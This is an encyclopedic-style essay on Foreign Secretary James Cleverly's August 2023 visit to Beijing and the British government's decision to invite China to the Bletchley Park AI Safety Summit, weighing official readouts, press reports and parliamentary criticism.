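# James Cleverly's August 2023 visit to Beijing and China's invitation to the Bletchley AI summit

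## British policy on China and the plan for an AI summit, to August 2023

On 30 August 2023 James Cleverly became the first British Foreign Secretary to visit China in five years. Within three weeks Britain confirmed that it had invited China to its AI Safety Summit, a meeting of governments, companies and researchers at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. On the first day of the summit China joined the Bletchley Declaration, a non-binding statement on the risks of AI. Whether Cleverly's visit helped bring China to Bletchley depends a good deal on how far the British government had already moved towards an invitation before he went.

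### Protect, align, engage

The China policy that Cleverly took to Beijing came from the UK government's *Integrated Review Refresh 2023* (2023), the March update of its 2021 foreign and defence strategy. In the foreword, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak called China an "epoch-defining challenge" to the kind of international order Britain wanted. The government said it had revised its policy because China's size made it matter to almost every global issue, and because the Chinese Communist Party was giving Britain more cause for concern, for instance by drawing closer to Russia during the invasion of Ukraine.

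The policy has three parts. "Protect" means stronger national security measures wherever the Chinese Communist Party's actions threaten British people or prosperity. It covers infrastructure, supply chains, universities and Britain's position in science and technology. "Align" means working more closely with allies and other partners because, as the government admitted, Britain can do little to influence Beijing alone. "Engage" means dealing directly with China, one to one and in international bodies, to keep relations open and predictable and to cooperate on global problems where possible. If security conflicts with another aim, security takes priority.

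AI fell mostly under the first two parts of the policy. The government's examples of cooperation under "engage" were climate and global health. The government named AI among five technologies in which Britain had to keep pace with strategic competitors, and it planned to shape the rules for AI through the G7, the OECD and other groupings, partly to counter authoritarian states that wanted more state control. Inviting China would have been consistent with the policy, because the government had committed itself to dialogue even with "systemic competitors", but a reader in March 2023 would have had little reason to predict an invitation.

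In the Foreign Secretary's annual Mansion House speech on 25 April 2023, Cleverly argued for engagement with China. His predecessors had used the speech to survey the world's problems, but he spent nearly all of it on China and rejected the hard line that some senior Conservatives wanted, as the BBC reported in *Foreign Secretary James Cleverly calls for constructive but robust relationship with China*. In *Our position on China*, Cleverly (2023) said that people often asked him to sum up China in one word, such as "threat", "partner" or "adversary", and called this "impossible, impractical and – most importantly – unwise".

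Keir Starmer, as prime minister, later told the Commons that Cleverly had used those words about calling China a threat. Full Fact checked the transcript for *What did James Cleverly say about China when he was foreign secretary?* and found that Cleverly had been talking about describing China in any single word.

Cleverly argued that decisions made in Beijing affect people in Britain whether or not Britain talks to Beijing, because China is the largest emitter of carbon, the largest source of active ingredients for medicines and the holder of the largest store of health data. He said that no major global problem can be solved without China, so refusing to talk gives up what influence Britain has, and he spoke of "an obligation to future generations to engage". As evidence that engagement works, he cited British research that persuaded the Chinese agriculture ministry in 2017 to restrict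 colistin, an antibiotic used in animal feed, after which sales fell by 90%. He also gave Britain some credit for the conduct of the Beijing-based Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which froze all its projects in Russia within a week of the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The colistin case is stronger evidence because it has a definite cause and a measured result, whereas for the bank he pointed only to Britain's standing as a founding member.

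The speech was tough on China. Cleverly compared the camps in Xinjiang to the gulag and pressed China to explain its military build-up. He did not mention AI, but his argument applies to it almost unchanged, and within three months he was applying it to AI himself.

### Five years without a visit

Jeremy Hunt had been the last British foreign secretary to visit Beijing, in July 2018. *AI summit a litmus test for UK approach toward China*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, mentions the five-year gap but does not explain it. No single dispute accounts for the gap, but the pandemic contributed, since China kept its borders largely closed from early 2020 until January 2023.

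Political disputes also divided Britain and China. Britain opened a path to citizenship for Hong Kong people after China curbed the city's freedoms, and by December 2022 it had approved 153,708 applications. It imposed asset freezes and travel bans over human rights abuses in Xinjiang, and China imposed sanctions on British parliamentarians. The UK government also listed new legal powers over the security of its 5G network, a smaller Chinese role in civil nuclear power, and a public warning from the head of MI5, the domestic security service, about Chinese espionage and interference.

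British ministers had changed their minds about China more than once. In the 2010s George Osborne, then chancellor, had hailed a "golden era" of relations. In April 2022 Liz Truss, then Foreign Secretary, used her own Mansion House speech to group Beijing with Moscow as aggressors, as Yu recalled in *Could the UK's new China policy prevent a second cold war?*. Chatham House's *Cleverly's calculation makes ambivalence a clear policy* (2023) welcomed his speech for settling on a balance after years of swinging between extremes. Cleverly's position gave a Foreign Secretary good reason to visit Beijing, a trip that would have been hard to justify on Truss's view.

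### A summit for "like-minded" countries

Sunak announced the summit on 7 June 2023, during a trip to Washington to meet President Biden. According to the UK government's *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, participants would consider the risks of AI, including those from "frontier" systems (the most capable general-purpose models), and discuss how countries could work together to reduce those risks.

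The government said it would invite "key countries", along with leading technology companies and researchers, but did not name the countries. The rest of its wording suggested that it meant allies. Sunak would stress the importance of "likeminded allies" while in Washington, and he had already discussed AI with the other G7 leaders at Hiroshima in May. Yet in the same announcement the government ranked Britain third in the world in AI, behind the United States and China, so it would be odd to leave China out of a summit of the key countries in AI.

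Within a day, two senior Conservatives said that China should be invited to the summit. No 10, the prime minister's office, had spoken only of inviting like-minded countries, which suggested that China would be left out, as Devlin (2023) reported in *Invite China to your AI summit, senior Tory MPs tell Rishi Sunak*. Tobias Ellwood, who chaired the Commons defence committee, said China should "absolutely" be there. He compared AI to nuclear power and argued that the danger could grow if the rules did not have everyone's full support from the start. Alicia Kearns, chair of the foreign affairs committee, wanted Britain to understand China's AI capabilities better and to seek common standards.

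Sunak did not take the advice at first. That summer a member of the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs that questions the prime minister, asked him whether the summit would be open to all nations, like the International Atomic Energy Agency, the nuclear watchdog to which China and Russia both belong. According to The Independent's *World 'a long way' from alliance on AI, Sunak says*, he replied that the summit would bring together people "thinking about these things in a similar way". He said that any AI equivalent of the agency was a long way off, and that it made sense "in the first instance" to talk to like-minded countries. The phrase "in the first instance" left room for others later, but his answer makes it fairly clear that China was not among the countries he first planned to invite.

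### The Security Council, 18 July

Britain held the rotating presidency of the UN Security Council in July, and on the 18th Cleverly chaired the Council's first meeting on AI. He argued that because AI would affect every country, "we must involve and engage the widest coalition of international actors" (UN Security Council, *9381st meeting*, 2023). He then announced the autumn summit, with China's ambassador present, but did not say who would be invited.

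Cleverly was more direct in an interview with ITV News before the session. He said Britain, China and every other country had "a real incentive to work collaboratively" on AI because the technology would not respect borders. Tullis, in *The UK wants to work with China on AI*, took this to cover both the development and the regulation of AI. Cleverly had therefore publicly favoured working with China on AI six weeks before he went to Beijing.

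China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, called in the Council for ethics to come first, for safe and controllable AI, for equal access for developing countries, for open cooperation and for peaceful use. Some of his proposals overlapped with the British agenda, including systems to warn of risks, testing of AI over its whole life cycle, and an assurance that people could "press the pause button at critical moments". He also cited a Chinese government paper from February that offered more exchanges with other countries on the security of AI.

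The disagreement was mostly about who should make the rules, and where. Zhang wanted the United Nations to have the central coordinating role and each country to be free to govern AI according to its own conditions. Cleverly's first principle was that AI should support freedom and democracy. Zhang also attacked certain developed countries for building "exclusive small clubs" and obstructing the technological progress of others. He did not mention the British summit, and his complaint reads more like one about Western limits on technology exports, though a summit only for like-minded countries would also have fitted his description.

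Japan gave an early sign of its position at the same meeting. Takei Shunsuke, its state minister for foreign affairs, wanted AI to develop in line with democratic values and said it "should not be a tool for rulers". He pointed to the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7 talks on generative AI that Japan was leading. The American delegate, Jeffrey DeLaurentis, said no state should use AI to censor or repress people, though he named no country and offered to work with "all relevant parties". Opinion in Congress was harsher. On the same day Mike Gallagher, a Republican congressman, told a House subcommittee that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to "weaponise AI" against democracies, and that the rules for AI should reflect American ideals rather than the party's.

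### The open guest list

On 10 August the government appointed two people to prepare the summit as the prime minister's representatives. Matt Clifford ran Entrepreneur First, a company that backs start-ups, and chaired the government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Jonathan Black was a former deputy national security adviser who had also been Britain's "sherpa", or chief negotiator, for the G7 and G20. The UK government's announcement, *Experts to lead AI Safety Summit preparations as new funding announced*, described their job as rallying "leading AI nations", companies and experts. Being a leading AI nation is a different criterion from being like-minded, and China plainly meets it. The wording may have been only a press officer's choice, but the government used the phrase again two weeks later.

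The law firm Akin's *UK "Global AI Summit" Update* (2023), published on the day of the appointments, listed China's participation "in some form" as an open question, along with the summit's date and who in government was in charge. The UK government announced the date and venue on 24 August, six days before the visit, in *Iconic Bletchley Park to host UK AI Safety Summit in early November*. It said the names of those attending would follow "in due course".

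By then researchers had set out the case for inviting China in some detail. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research organisation, had held a small private workshop on what the summit should try to achieve, which Garfinkel and Heim wrote up in *What Should the Global Summit on AI Safety Try to Accomplish?*. Several participants thought the summit might be the only real chance to include China, because the G7, the OECD and any meeting called by Washington would exclude it by default, and the UN, which includes everyone, might be too slow. Leaving China out permanently was not an option, because reckless development there could endanger every other country, and export controls on advanced chips would probably only delay that development.

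The most important step in Garfinkel and Heim's argument was that China should be invited to the first summit, rather than to a second one after the democracies had worked out a position. They argued that China was more likely to accept rules it had helped to write, and that its own AI policy was still taking shape and might soon become much harder to influence. A late invitation could therefore be far less useful than an early one.

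One participant opposed inviting China at all. The write-up lists three possible drawbacks: other guests might lose enthusiasm, the room would see more disagreement, and people might avoid some subjects with Chinese officials present. Smaller side meetings could partly address these problems. The write-up leaves open whether the benefits outweigh the drawbacks and suggests consulting the other likely guests.

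Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which works on AI risks, was less patient. He said a summit with China could be a "turning point", while one without it might do harm because Beijing could conclude that the West meant to use AI against it. O'Callaghan reported this in *Rishi Sunak told success of global AI summit rests on China's attendance*, a week before Cleverly's trip. Tegmark's claim is stronger than GovAI's and harder to test, since it depends on a guess about how Chinese leaders would interpret being excluded.

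In the days before the visit, Politico reported that Britain was considering some role for China despite resistance from likely guests, including Japan, the United States and the European Union, according to Sumability's digest of the story, *China expected at UK AI summit despite pushback from allies*. Japan wanted the democracies to agree on a common approach to governing AI before anyone brought China in, the sequence that the GovAI workshop had warned about. American and EU officials also had reservations but left the choice to London. One compromise under discussion was to admit China to the policy talks but keep it out of the main diplomatic events.

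Much of Politico's account came from anonymous sources, so it is better evidence of the mood in Whitehall than of any settled plan. The mood leaned towards an invitation, and one senior British official already thought China was likely to attend. The Foreign Office and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology were handling the arrangements, but the decision was No 10's and had not yet been made.

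## The Beijing visit of 30 August 2023: the talks, the mention of AI and the criticism

Both governments formally announced Cleverly's trip to Beijing on 29 August, the day before it took place. Wang Yi, who had become China's foreign minister again that summer, had invited him, according to China Daily's *UK foreign secretary to visit China on Wednesday* (2023). The Foreign Office's announcement, *Foreign Secretary visits Beijing to further British interests* (2023), gave the aims as cyber security, international security, human rights and cooperation on global problems such as climate change.

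A former aide who oversaw Cleverly's communications and also worked on China policy wrote about the trip in October 2025 for ConservativeHome, a news and comment site for Conservatives. He said the visit was "on, off, on, off almost to departure" because Beijing signalled that Britain's handling of certain awkward disputes had consequences.

### The talks

Cleverly first met Han Zheng, China's vice president, at the Great Hall of the People. Caroline Wilson, the British ambassador, went with him, according to the China-Britain Business Council (CBBC). Han was a pointed choice of host for a visitor who wanted to talk about Hong Kong. He had played a leading role in the crackdown there, as *UK needs to have ‘pragmatic’ working relations with China, says Cleverly* (McGrath, 2023) noted. Cleverly then gave the BBC an interview at the ambassador's residence and met Wang at the Diaoyutai State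 Guesthouse. *Britain’s foreign secretary defends trip to China* (The China Project, 2023) gives this order of events and adds a short private meeting with about 15 British business leaders.

The fullest British account is the Foreign Office's readout, or published summary, *Foreign Secretary’s meetings with China’s Foreign Minister and Vice President, August 2023* (2023). Readouts leave out what the government publishing them does not wish to stress. Cleverly said that the National Security Law Beijing had imposed on Hong Kong had damaged rights and freedoms there, as well as China's reputation. He raised the case of Jimmy Lai, the jailed newspaper owner and British citizen. He called on China to lift its sanctions on British parliamentarians immediately, and made clear how strongly Britain felt about the mass incarceration of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. He also set out British views on Chinese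 cyber activity, peace in the Taiwan Strait, the war in Ukraine, North Korea and nuclear proliferation. The Foreign Office reported agreement with the Chinese side on only two matters: AI, and the value of working together on global challenges such as climate change.

Cleverly also wanted to arrange a conversation between Sunak and Xi Jinping. He told Wang it was important for the two leaders "to have the opportunity to speak directly", The China Project reported. The G20 summit in New Delhi in September was the obvious occasion, although there were already reports that Xi might stay away. Sunak never met Xi in person. The aide later said this was partly because the government refused to compromise on "calling out the bad stuff".

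The Chinese accounts, both from the state news agency Xinhua, differ sharply from the British one. *Chinese FM holds talks with UK foreign secretary* (2023) reports that Wang called for dialogue and cooperation and told Britain to respect China's position on Taiwan. It ends with a line on Ukraine and Korea. *Chinese vice president meets UK foreign secretary* (2023) reports that Han asked each side to accommodate the other's core interests and called trade and economic cooperation the foundation of sound relations. Neither report mentions Hong Kong, Xinjiang, Lai or the sanctions. The British readout does not mention trade, although Xinhua reported that Cleverly told Wang British companies looked forward to exploring the Chinese market. Both governments plainly left out subjects that did not suit them, so a subject's absence from either side's account is poor evidence that nobody raised it.

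### The evidence on AI

Evidence from before the talks suggests that AI was not on the agenda. The Foreign Office did not mention AI on 29 August, even though it quoted Cleverly listing problems that nobody could solve without China: climate change, pandemics, economic instability and nuclear proliferation. On the day of the talks, Sunak's official spokesman told reporters that he did not expect AI to come up. He would not say whether the government meant to invite China to the summit, because the guest list was not final, according to The National's *Mutual respect is key as James Cleverly meets Chinese leaders in Beijing*.

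These statements described a plan, which was an imperfect guide to the talks. The Foreign Office had also said Cleverly would raise Tibet and the South China Sea, and neither is in the readout. The spokesman may also have had a reason to play down AI, since any discussion of it in Beijing would have led reporters to ask about the guest list again.

The British readout mentions AI in one sentence near the end. According to the sentence, the two sides agreed that AI could bring huge opportunities, but also that countries had to work together worldwide to reduce the risks and set up safeguards. The sentence follows a passage on both meetings, so it could refer to Han, Wang or both. It is close to the British government's argument for holding a summit. If the sentence is accurate, China's leaders had accepted the premise of the Bletchley meeting two months before it took place, but one sentence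 written by the British is weak evidence for that conclusion.

Neither Xinhua report mentions AI, but one from the state broadcaster CGTN does. *Wang Yi calls for stronger trust and more understanding with the UK* (2023) says Cleverly looked forward to more opportunities "in areas including technology, AI and green energy". Xinhua's version of the passage covers communication, understanding and opportunities in much the same order but omits the list of industries. Probably both outlets worked from one official Chinese text and Xinhua shortened it.

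In the Chinese version, Cleverly brought up AI as a business opportunity, with no mention of danger. The exact wording deserves little weight, because CGTN also had Cleverly "adhering to the one-China principle", which is Beijing's own term for its claim to Taiwan. The Foreign Affairs Committee's *Tilting horizons* (2023) pointed out that same day that British policy is only to acknowledge the Chinese position, not to declare adherence to it. CGTN reworded him on Taiwan and could easily have done the same on AI, though it is harder to see why it would have invented the subject.

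Cleverly gave his own account three weeks later in the United States, during the week of the UN General Assembly. He said that in Beijing he had raised deep disagreements over Xinjiang, Hong Kong and Taiwan, and had also discussed shared concerns, including how to benefit from AI and how to "address the challenges and potential dangers of that technology", according to the transcript of the Council on Foreign Relations' *A Conversation With UK Foreign Secretary James Cleverly*. His account matches the readout, which his own department wrote.

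The former aide wrote in ConservativeHome that he was listening as part of the British delegation when the talk turned to the two countries' shared interest in agreed limits on the development of AI. By his account, Wang replied, "AI could help us to a better future. Or it could kill us all." The aide called this unexpectedly frank.

The quotation may be inaccurate. The aide published it two years after the event, and he got at least one detail wrong elsewhere in the article. He counted Alicia Kearns among the MPs China had sanctioned, but she is not one of the five the House of Lords Library names. He was also in charge of Cleverly's communications at the time, so his memory and the readout are not fully independent. However, he had little to gain from the story, because his article was about the collapse of a spying case and Labour's dealings with Beijing, and he used the remark on AI only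 as an opening. Wang's two sentences also follow the same order as the readout, with the promise first and the danger second.

All this is good evidence that Cleverly and Wang discussed AI, and fairly good evidence that they discussed its risks. The conversation was probably short. If the spokesman was being straightforward, it was also unplanned, and Cleverly did not go to Beijing to bring China into the summit.

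None of these sources says that Cleverly delivered an invitation. The omission from the official accounts is only weak evidence that he didn't, because No 10 was refusing to discuss China's invitation with reporters that day and would hardly have let the Foreign Office announce it. The omission from the aide's article is slightly stronger evidence, because an invitation would have fitted the anecdote, though not the argument. At the Council on Foreign Relations, Marc Rotenberg, who runs the Center for AI and Digital Policy, asked Cleverly how civil society and independent academics would get into the summit. Cleverly said he would pass the point to "the prime minister's team with regard to attendance". This suggests that he did not control the guest list, although he could still have sounded Wang out informally.

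### The charge of appeasement

Most criticism at home was about whether Cleverly should have gone at all, and much of it came from his own party. Iain Duncan Smith, a former Conservative leader and one of the sanctioned MPs, called the trip "the latest stage of project Kowtow". He said it smelled "terribly of appeasement" because ministers wanted more business and so did not want to upset China too much. For the visit to succeed, he said, Cleverly had to tell the Chinese "categorically and publicly" that their behaviour was unforgivable. He named genocide, torture, slave labour and the Hong Kong law. The Independent's *James Cleverly’s China visit is ‘latest stage of project Kowtow’* reported these remarks.

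The trip failed that test, since the Foreign Office's language was much milder. Duncan Smith's suspicion about trade also had some basis, since both Xinhua reports mentioned business and the British readout did not. He later told PoliticsHome, though, that he had no "problem" with engaging China and wanted Britain to be tougher about it.

Graham Stringer, a Labour member of the Foreign Affairs Committee, was harsher. He called Cleverly "the worst foreign secretary for appeasement since Lord Halifax", who held the post when Britain was making concessions to Hitler. In PoliticsHome's *Foreign Secretary Defends China Diplomacy Despite Criticism From MPs*, Stringer said he did not trust Cleverly to raise human rights and that Cleverly really wanted "a sleazy trade deal". His main evidence was Cleverly's response after staff of the Chinese consulate in Manchester beat a Hong Kong protester in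 October 2022. Stringer said Cleverly had not even called in the Chinese ambassador. The Foreign Affairs Committee thought the government should have expelled the officials involved, including the consul general.

The former aide has since given the government's side of the Manchester case. Britain let the police investigate, then asked China to waive the immunity of six officials so that the police could interview them, and threatened expulsions if China refused. If Britain had expelled them immediately, he wrote, China would have removed six much more senior people from the British embassy. China later quietly told Britain that all six had gone, and it removed nobody from the British embassy. If his account is right, this is a reasonable defence of not expelling them at once, but it does not explain why Cleverly could not have summoned the ambassador.

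Stringer also objected to AI talks in particular. He said that China had been stealing British intellectual property for 30 years, that AI was a very dangerous new technology, and that Britain should not cooperate with China on it. He did not want China invited to the summit "in any capacity". Neil Coyle, another Labour member of the committee, found it "extraordinary" that ministers could pretend China was welcome at an AI conference, given its record at home and its cyber attacks on Taiwan. He thought the policy contradicted itself, because the government had blocked the Chinese company Huawei from contracts and banned TikTok, whose parent company is Chinese, from its departments.

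The inconsistency Coyle alleged is less clear than he suggested. Keeping Chinese equipment out of British networks falls under "protect", the first part of the government's China policy, and does not rule out talking to Chinese officials about common dangers. Stringer's point about theft is more awkward for the government, but how serious it is depends on what happens at the meeting, since discussing risks gives away much less than joint research would.

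Cleverly responded to the criticism throughout the day mainly by defending engagement. "The only way to influence China is to engage with China", he said, and he said he had raised human rights in "every single one" of his meetings with Chinese officials. He told the BBC that disengaging would not be "credible" and that a lack of direct contact could breed "mistrust and errors" (The Financial Express, *Disengaging with China not credible, says UK foreign secy*, 2023).

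The BBC's correspondent, Stephen McDonell, then asked him for a concrete example of a visit that had improved human rights in China. Cleverly did not give one, saying that influence would not bring an "instant reaction" and that Britain had to be patient and consistent. In April he had cited a Chinese restriction on an antibiotic as proof that engagement works, but he had no equivalent for human rights, the subject his critics cared about most.

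Cleverly gave a better answer in September, when his host at the Council on Foreign Relations told him that some in Parliament found the government too soft on China. He asked for an example, then pointed to new legal powers to protect British industries from Chinese takeovers. He also said that objecting in person to a Chinese minister about Xinjiang, Hong Kong, Taiwan and the sanctions was not soft.

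David Lammy, Labour's shadow foreign secretary, said the first test was whether Cleverly could get the sanctions on parliamentarians lifted. China had still not lifted them when the aide wrote in October 2025. Benedict Rogers, who ran the campaign group Hong Kong Watch, welcomed the mention of Lai but wondered whether the visit had been "a tick-box exercise before getting on to other matters". The China Project's *U.K. foreign secretary leaves Beijing empty-handed but relieved* (2023) reports both reactions. It also includes the academic James Gethyn Evans's comparison of Cleverly with Gina Raimondo, the American commerce secretary, who had just been to China too and had said that American companies saw it as "uninvestable". Evans thought the remark had probably spared her some criticism at home. Cleverly made no similar remark, so his critics could present the trip as a surrender.

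### The missing China strategy

The Foreign Affairs Committee published its report on the day of the talks, and press coverage presented the two as conflicting. The timing was at least partly a coincidence. The Commons had ordered the report to be printed on 18 July, so its contents were not a response to the trip.

The committee described the activities of the Chinese Communist Party as a threat to Britain, but its main complaint was that hardly anyone knew what the government's China policy was. Liz Truss, as foreign secretary, had told the committee in June 2022 that a China strategy existed but was not public. The MPs understood that it was too highly classified for even some senior ministers to see. They called the two pages on China in the March policy update a "facile answer". Universities and businesses could not tell which Chinese partnerships were acceptable, and anyone who wanted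 a risky partnership could plead ignorance. Germany had published a China strategy, so Britain could publish an unclassified version of its own, with guidance for sensitive industries. Henry Smith, a Conservative on the committee, told PoliticsHome that policy so far had been "ad hoc".

The government turned the request down in March 2024. It said it had already set out its approach and "does not intend to publish an additional China Strategy", according to Wired-Gov's *FAC* (2024).

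The Foreign Affairs Committee did not oppose visits like Cleverly's. It wanted "space for dialogue—with vocal disagreement", and cooperation wherever that posed no risk to British security. The visit clearly fits the call for dialogue, but the committee's members disagreed about whether talks on AI posed a security risk. A published strategy might have told them the government's view.

### Support for talks on AI

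Alicia Kearns, who chaired the committee, had wanted China at the summit since June. On the day of the visit she told PoliticsHome that China was an AI competitor, and that Britain should try where possible to persuade it that global rules were needed. She hoped such rules would also restrain China's use of AI to undermine other states. She accepted that there were limits to what Britain could share, and said that the extent of cooperation would depend on China's future behaviour. Her case for engagement was narrower than Cleverly's, because she saw China as one of the dangers the rules were meant to contain.

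Kearns also had reservations about the trip. She had spoken to Cleverly before he arrived and urged him to press China on human rights and its intimidation of people living in Britain. She said the visit "needs to achieve outcomes in Britain's interests", McGrath reported. She also wanted him to balance it with a visit to Taiwan.

Greg Clark, the Conservative chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, made the most practical proposal. He told PoliticsHome that the summit should be open to all countries, with smaller groups of like-minded countries discussing AI and national security. His committee's report, *The governance of artificial intelligence* (2023), came out the next day. The MPs recommended inviting "as wide a range of countries as possible", because AI's effects cross borders and the summit should build a shared international understanding of the technology. They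 also wanted a separate forum in which countries with liberal, democratic values could protect one another against "those actors—state and otherwise—who are enemies of these values".

Sunak had put the like-minded countries first, and Clark's committee had in effect reversed that order. Under its plan, everyone would attend from the start, and the allies would hold their more sensitive discussions separately. That would meet part of Stringer's objection, since China could attend without hearing anything that bore on British security. It would not have satisfied Stringer, also a member of the committee, who wanted China excluded altogether.

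## How China came to be invited, September to October 2023

While Cleverly was in Beijing on 30 August, No 10 told reporters that the summit's guest list was not final. On 19 September, Cleverly announced that Britain had invited China. The government did not say when it had sent the invitation or who had signed it. Other evidence gives a clearer idea of the date than of the sender.

### The date and the sender

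The best account of the decision comes from Matt Clifford, one of the two people who prepared the summit for Sunak. In ChinaTalk's *Matt Clifford*, an interview for a newsletter on China and technology, he said the government decided "early on" that an international conversation about governing AI would not be credible unless Britain at least invited China. He gave no date, but he said he had worked on the summit for only ten weeks before a two-week handover, and ten weeks before 1 November is 23 August. If he meant early in his own work on the summit, the government decided in late August or early September, about when Cleverly went to Beijing and possibly before.

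A week after the summit, Clifford told MPs that he had done "a lot of work with the Chinese Government". The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's transcript, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023), also records him as mentioning "the summer preparation". This would be useful evidence of early contact, but he may well have said "the summit preparation".

The formal approach to other governments seems to have begun in early September. Paul Scully, a technology minister, said in a parliamentary answer dated 12 September that Michelle Donelan, the science secretary, had that week launched "the start of formal engagement" before the summit (text in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). By 15 September the Guardian was reporting that No 10 had invited China. Two days later the state newspaper China Daily still treated the question as unsettled, though its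 editorial writers may not have known about the invitation. The invitation therefore most likely went out in the first half of September, after Cleverly's return, even if the decision to invite China was made earlier.

Who sent the invitation is less clear. Hughes reported in *China invited to Sunak’s AI summit despite Westminster spy row* (2023) that No 10 would not say whether it had invited Xi Jinping himself, and that it said each country would choose its own representative. An Irish minister told his parliament that he had gone to Bletchley at Donelan's invitation (Oireachtas, *Dáil Éireann Debate*, 2023), so she may have signed China's invitation too. When a parliamentarian asked her in November to publish the invitation, her department replied with a link to the list of organisations that had attended (Parallel Parliament, *AI Safety Summit*, 2023). Sunak later defended the decision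 to invite China as his own.

### The meeting with Li Qiang

Sunak met Li Qiang, China's premier, at the G20 summit in New Delhi on 10 September. It was a chance to raise Bletchley, but neither government's account of the meeting mentions AI. No 10 described a business-like 20-minute conversation in which Sunak complained about Chinese interference in British democracy. The two men also touched on Ukraine and trade, according to STV News' *PM hits out at Chinese interference in meeting with premier*. In his *PM statement on the G20 Summit* to the Commons the next day, Sunak (2023) added human rights and international law to these topics. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2023) reported that both leaders wanted more cooperation in science and technology, which could include AI but is too general to be strong evidence that they discussed it.

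Sunak told MPs that there had been "a good conversation about AI" at the G20 and that most countries were approaching the subject in a similar way, according to Parallel Parliament's *G20 Summit Debate* (2023). He was talking about the G20 as a whole. This was close to the test he had set in the summer for the AI summit's guests, but he did not say whether China now met it.

### The spying case

Sunak had to spend much of his time with Li on interference because the Sunday Times had revealed that weekend that police had arrested two men on 13 March on suspicion of spying for Beijing. One, Christopher Cash, was a researcher in Parliament with links to several senior Conservatives, including Alicia Kearns and the security minister, Tom Tugendhat. The other, Christopher Berry, was a teacher and researcher who had worked in China. Cash said he was completely innocent, and both men have always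 denied the allegations (New Statesman, 2025).

The story immediately prompted questions about Cleverly's trip. Iain Duncan Smith asked, "What price was Cleverly's kowtow visit to Beijing?" In the Commons on 11 September, Keir Starmer, then leader of the opposition, asked whether Cleverly had known of the arrest before he went and whether he had raised it there. Sunak replied that he could "absolutely confirm" that Cleverly had raised "those issues", by which he meant interference in British democracy, including the sanctions on MPs and activity of the kind alleged (Parallel Parliament, 2023). He did not say whether Cleverly had known of the arrest or had mentioned this particular case.

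Prosecutors charged both men in April 2024 under the Official Secrets Act 1911, and both pleaded not guilty that October. The case never came to trial. Parkinson (2025), the director of public prosecutions, explained why in a letter to the chairs of four parliamentary committees. The Act required prosecutors to show that the information could be useful to "an enemy". Judges had ruled in 2024, in a case about Russia, that a country posing a current threat to national security could count as an enemy. Prosecutors therefore needed their main government witness, the deputy national security adviser, to say that China had been such a threat between the end of 2021 and February 2023.

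Prosecutors first asked the government's witness in June 2024 to say that China was a threat to national security. At a last meeting on 9 September 2025 he still would not say it, and noted that successive governments had declined to put China in that category. Prosecutors dropped the case six days later. Parliament's Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy found no evidence of a coordinated high-level effort to make the case collapse, but called the process at times "shambolic", according to Wired-Gov's *China spy case* (2025). The witness had taken eight months to produce his second statement, and the committee never established why.

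Sunak's government had also been careful about the word "threat" in 2023. Sunak called China a "challenge", and when his justice secretary, Alex Chalk, said "threat" on television the morning of the Li meeting, Chalk corrected himself and asked for forgiveness. Parkinson said prosecutors had asked about the facts, not what ministers were willing to say in public. Even so, the language that gave Sunak room to deal with Beijing seems to have made it harder to prosecute people accused of spying for China.

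None of this had happened yet in September 2023. The arrests were six months old and the police had known about them all along, so the government as a whole learned nothing new about China from the news. But the news made an invitation much harder to defend to Conservative MPs, some of whom were already demanding that Sunak officially call China a threat.

### One day or two

One way to placate them was to let China into only part of the summit. According to Global Times' *UK inviting China to AI summit shows Beijing's indispensable significance* (2023), the Guardian reported in September that Sunak was considering keeping Chinese officials out of half of it because of concerns about spying. Jeremy Hunt, by then chancellor, said that China would not attend every part. When Cleverly announced the invitation, Sunak's representatives were still discussing with China what it would attend. As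 late as 26 October, *Liz Truss ‘deeply disturbed’ by Sunak’s invitation to China* (Forrest and Devlin, 2023) reported that Chinese officials would come for the first day only, which turned out to be wrong.

Clifford told MPs that the plan had not changed. He said the organisers had decided early to open the first day to everyone, and that it was "always the intention" to hold one session on the second day for like-minded countries alone. That session was about governments testing companies' AI models before release, which involves close cooperation on security. By his account, China was absent from it less because of any quarrel than because the two groups of governments had no companies in common to test, since Chinese AI companies had no customers outside China and western ones had none inside it.

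Clifford is probably right that the closed session was not a response to the spying case. Politico had reported in August, before anyone outside government was discussing the arrests, that officials were considering a limited role for China. But "always" doesn't fit well with the fact that ministers were still deciding on the details in late September. It seems likely that the organisers planned a private session for allies from early on and left open how much of the rest China would attend. The arrests then probably helped those who wanted China to attend less.

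### The government's case

In a statement on 19 September, Cleverly said Britain could not protect its people from the dangers of AI while shutting out "one of the leading nations in AI tech", and he repeated the formula of protect, align and engage. When reporters asked Sunak's spokesman whether China now counted as like-minded, he called it an authoritarian country that posed a significant challenge, and said Britain should engage with it only when that served the British public. The government had in effect dropped its original requirement that the countries it invited be like-minded.

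At the UN General Assembly that week, Cleverly and Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, defended the decision in an interview with the Financial Times. "We can't pretend China is not going to be active in these issues," Cleverly said, adding that a global problem would need a global response. Dowden said he was "totally clear" about the danger China posed to national security, but did not think "meaningful multilateralism" was possible without China. He said he had already had "positive conversations" about its involvement.

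Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI, told UKTN (2023) in October that snubbing China risked a "bipolar world" in which two camps dealt with the dangers of the most advanced AI separately, leaving everyone less safe. He also tried to reassure people who feared that Britain would give away its technology, saying in City AM's *UK minister* that the summit was about safety and "absolutely not" about advances in AI that Britain would want to share only with allies.

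These arguments make a good case that China matters, since a dangerous AI system built there could harm people in Britain whatever the like-minded countries had agreed among themselves. They are weaker on what an invitation would achieve. Cleverly's conclusion follows only if a day or two of talks with Chinese officials would change what Chinese companies or the Chinese government later did, and neither he nor Dowden explained how it would. Clifford's claim was more modest and easier to defend. He thought a worldwide discussion would lack credibility if the second-largest AI power was not invited, which would be true even if China refused to come.

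### The case against

Duncan Smith told the Daily Mail, in remarks that HuffPost UK repeated, that Britain should exclude China because it was not part of the "free world". He called China a threat and said that "engaging with them only makes us look weak". He may be right about how the invitation looked in Beijing, but that leaves open how Britain should deal with a risk that comes partly from China. Some people would see a threat from China as a reason to talk to it.

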